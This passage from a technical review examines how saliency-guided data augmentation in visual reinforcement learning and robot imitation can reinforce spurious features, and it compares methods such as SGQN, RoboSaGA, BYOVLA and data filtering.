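The two-number image $(s, 3s)$ shows how relying on the policy's own saliency can backfire. Ordinary training ends with weights of $(0.1, 0.3)$, so removing the background changes the output nine times as much as removing the object, and a saliency map highlights the background. TLDA would then protect the background and alter the object.

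Suppose each altered copy has a random object and the original background. Only the background still predicts the right output on the copies, so training on originals and copies moves the weights to $(0, 1/3)$. This raises the background's share of the output from 90 to 100 per cent. SGQN's first loss has the same effect, because it reaches zero only when removing the object makes no difference. RoboSaGA's softer blending doesn't prevent this. If we use the size of each weight as its saliency and train on an equal mix of originals and copies, the object's weight ends up slightly below zero.

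The result is the opposite if the background is weaker than the object. With an image of $(s, s/3)$, only 10 per cent of the output depends on the background after ordinary training. The saliency map highlights the object, and altering the background removes that dependence. In this example, saliency-guided augmentation strengthens the policy's reliance on whichever feature it already uses more.

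Random overlay has no such bias. Suppose each copy is an equal blend of $(s, 3s)$ and an unrelated image whose entries are $\pm 1$ and $\pm 3$, with random signs. The blend adds noise to each entry in proportion to its strength, so with the best weights each entry contributes half the output. The background's share falls from 90 to 50 per cent, and no one needs to know which entry is the object.

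That is enough for many new backgrounds, since the output still has the right sign on average when the background is unrelated. It isn't enough if the correlation reverses. With a test image of $(s, -3s)$, the contributions of the object and the background cancel, and the output is zero. A policy trained with strong augmentation can therefore pass a test with new backgrounds and still fail when a familiar feature predicts something different than it did in training.

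The benchmarks above mostly test new scenery, so they are poorly suited to detecting this. Colour correlations are even harder for human-guided augmentation to remove when the colour belongs to a marked object. If every heavy box in training is red, protecting the boxes from augmentation also preserves the link between redness and weight.

#### Does this happen in practice?

Bertoin and colleagues note in an appendix that an untrained network's saliency map is close to random, so the first masks keep pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the agent can still learn accurate Q-values from what remains. As the Q-values improve, the saliency maps become sharper, which improves the masks.

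This explains why bad early masks don't stop the agent from learning, but not why the later masks should settle on the right pixels. If a spurious feature predicts the return as well as the object does, the network can learn accurate Q-values from either, and the first loss favours whichever it already uses more.

Their results are still somewhat reassuring. The robot's shadow moves with the robot, so it gives information about the robot's position that is unnecessary when the robot is visible. SGQN kept 80 per cent of its original score after video replaced the ground and the shadows. But the robot's body is probably a stronger signal than its shadow, and the two-number example also predicts a good outcome in that case.

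In another task, where a robot arm puts a peg in a box, SGQN did well in two of three changed scenes and badly in the third. In the third scene it scored −72, compared with 184 in training, while SAC scored −60, SVEA −21 and SODA 17. Bertoin and colleagues suggest that this scene had particularly difficult colours and textures. A mask that protected the wrong pixels could also produce this result, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

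RoboSaGA waits 10 passes through the data before using the saliency maps, and DGA2 waits 100,000 steps. The delay gives the network time to learn something about the task, but also time to settle on a shortcut. A direct test would add a cue that predicts the right action, such as the extra bar in Pong, then check whether the mask covers the cue and whether the policy's reliance on it grows. The experiments with TLDA, SGQN and RoboSaGA did not include such a test.

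Comparing the masks with human expectations would not be enough to judge them. Zhuang and colleagues found that saliency maps often missed the objects a person would mark. When a robot was placing a nut on a peg, the front camera's map left out both objects, though the hand camera's map highlighted the peg. Policies that used past observations had the least human-looking maps, but in the hardest task they performed better with new backgrounds than the policy whose maps looked sensible.

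### Judging relevance from outside the policy

Another approach is to have separate software decide what is relevant. In their 2025 study of object-centric attention, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues did this for Atari by hiding everything except the detected objects. This protects an agent from changes to the background, but it can't remove a shortcut that depends on an object. In Pong, the masked agent still saw the opponent's paddle and could still use it as a shortcut, although its score happened to hold up when the opponent froze.

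For robots, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, introduced BYOVLA, which edits the camera image while the robot works and leaves the policy unchanged. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that handles both images and text, reads the instruction and lists the irrelevant regions of the first image. A second model outlines them.
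2. The software blurs each irrelevant object, or adds noise to an irrelevant part of the background, and measures how much the policy's planned movements change.
3. If the average change is at least 2 millimetres for an object or 1 millimetre for a background, the software paints over the object or recolours the background.

BYOVLA automatically finds regions that are salient but irrelevant and removes them. Because it removes these regions instead of protecting them, it can't reinforce the policy's existing reliance on them.

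Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on two robot policies in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They report that it raised success by 20 to 40 per cent when there were distracting objects or changed backgrounds. Removing every irrelevant region, whether or not the policy reacted to it, worked less well, possibly because each edit can leave visible traces. In one example, the robot succeeded after BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a doughnut, but failed when the software also removed a knife and a cup.

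After an initial query of up to about three seconds, the checks and edits take about two seconds, so the researchers normally ran them once at the start and assumed the scene would stay still. They also chose the distractions partly because these weakened the policies. Most importantly, the method depends on the language model correctly judging what is relevant. The model could easily classify the opponent's paddle in Pong as relevant, as human annotators might.

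Marks made by a model can also replace human marks during training. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model to produce the saliency maps that imitation learning would otherwise get from human gaze. Automatic marks take less human effort, but they may not work as well. Real gaze worked better than automatically predicted targets in *GazeAct*, and a physical green screen worked better than automatic object detection in the robot experiments described earlier.

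### Changing the data instead

If a correlation in the data causes the problem, researchers can also weaken that correlation without deciding which pixels matter. In the bookshelf task from *CUPID*, filtering out the misleading demonstrations raised the success rate from 44 to 84 per cent without any masks, though someone had to run the robot and see how it failed.

Filtering works only if the remaining data contain cases that break the correlation. If every demonstration with a white background had shown a horizontal pull, removing some of them would not have shown the robot what else to do. New data can supply the missing cases, and sometimes a small amount is enough. A few altered levels made CoinRun agents much less likely to run past the coin, and filming one extra object from both viewpoints helped a real robot arm more than computer-generated views did.

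In a simulator, changing the training data can take less work than marking it. Delfosse and colleagues got a PPO agent to beat the frozen Pong opponent by training it against that opponent, without anyone drawing boxes on frames. But they could do this only because they already suspected that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. An agent trained only against a frozen opponent may also learn a new habit that fails against a moving one, so training against both would be safer.
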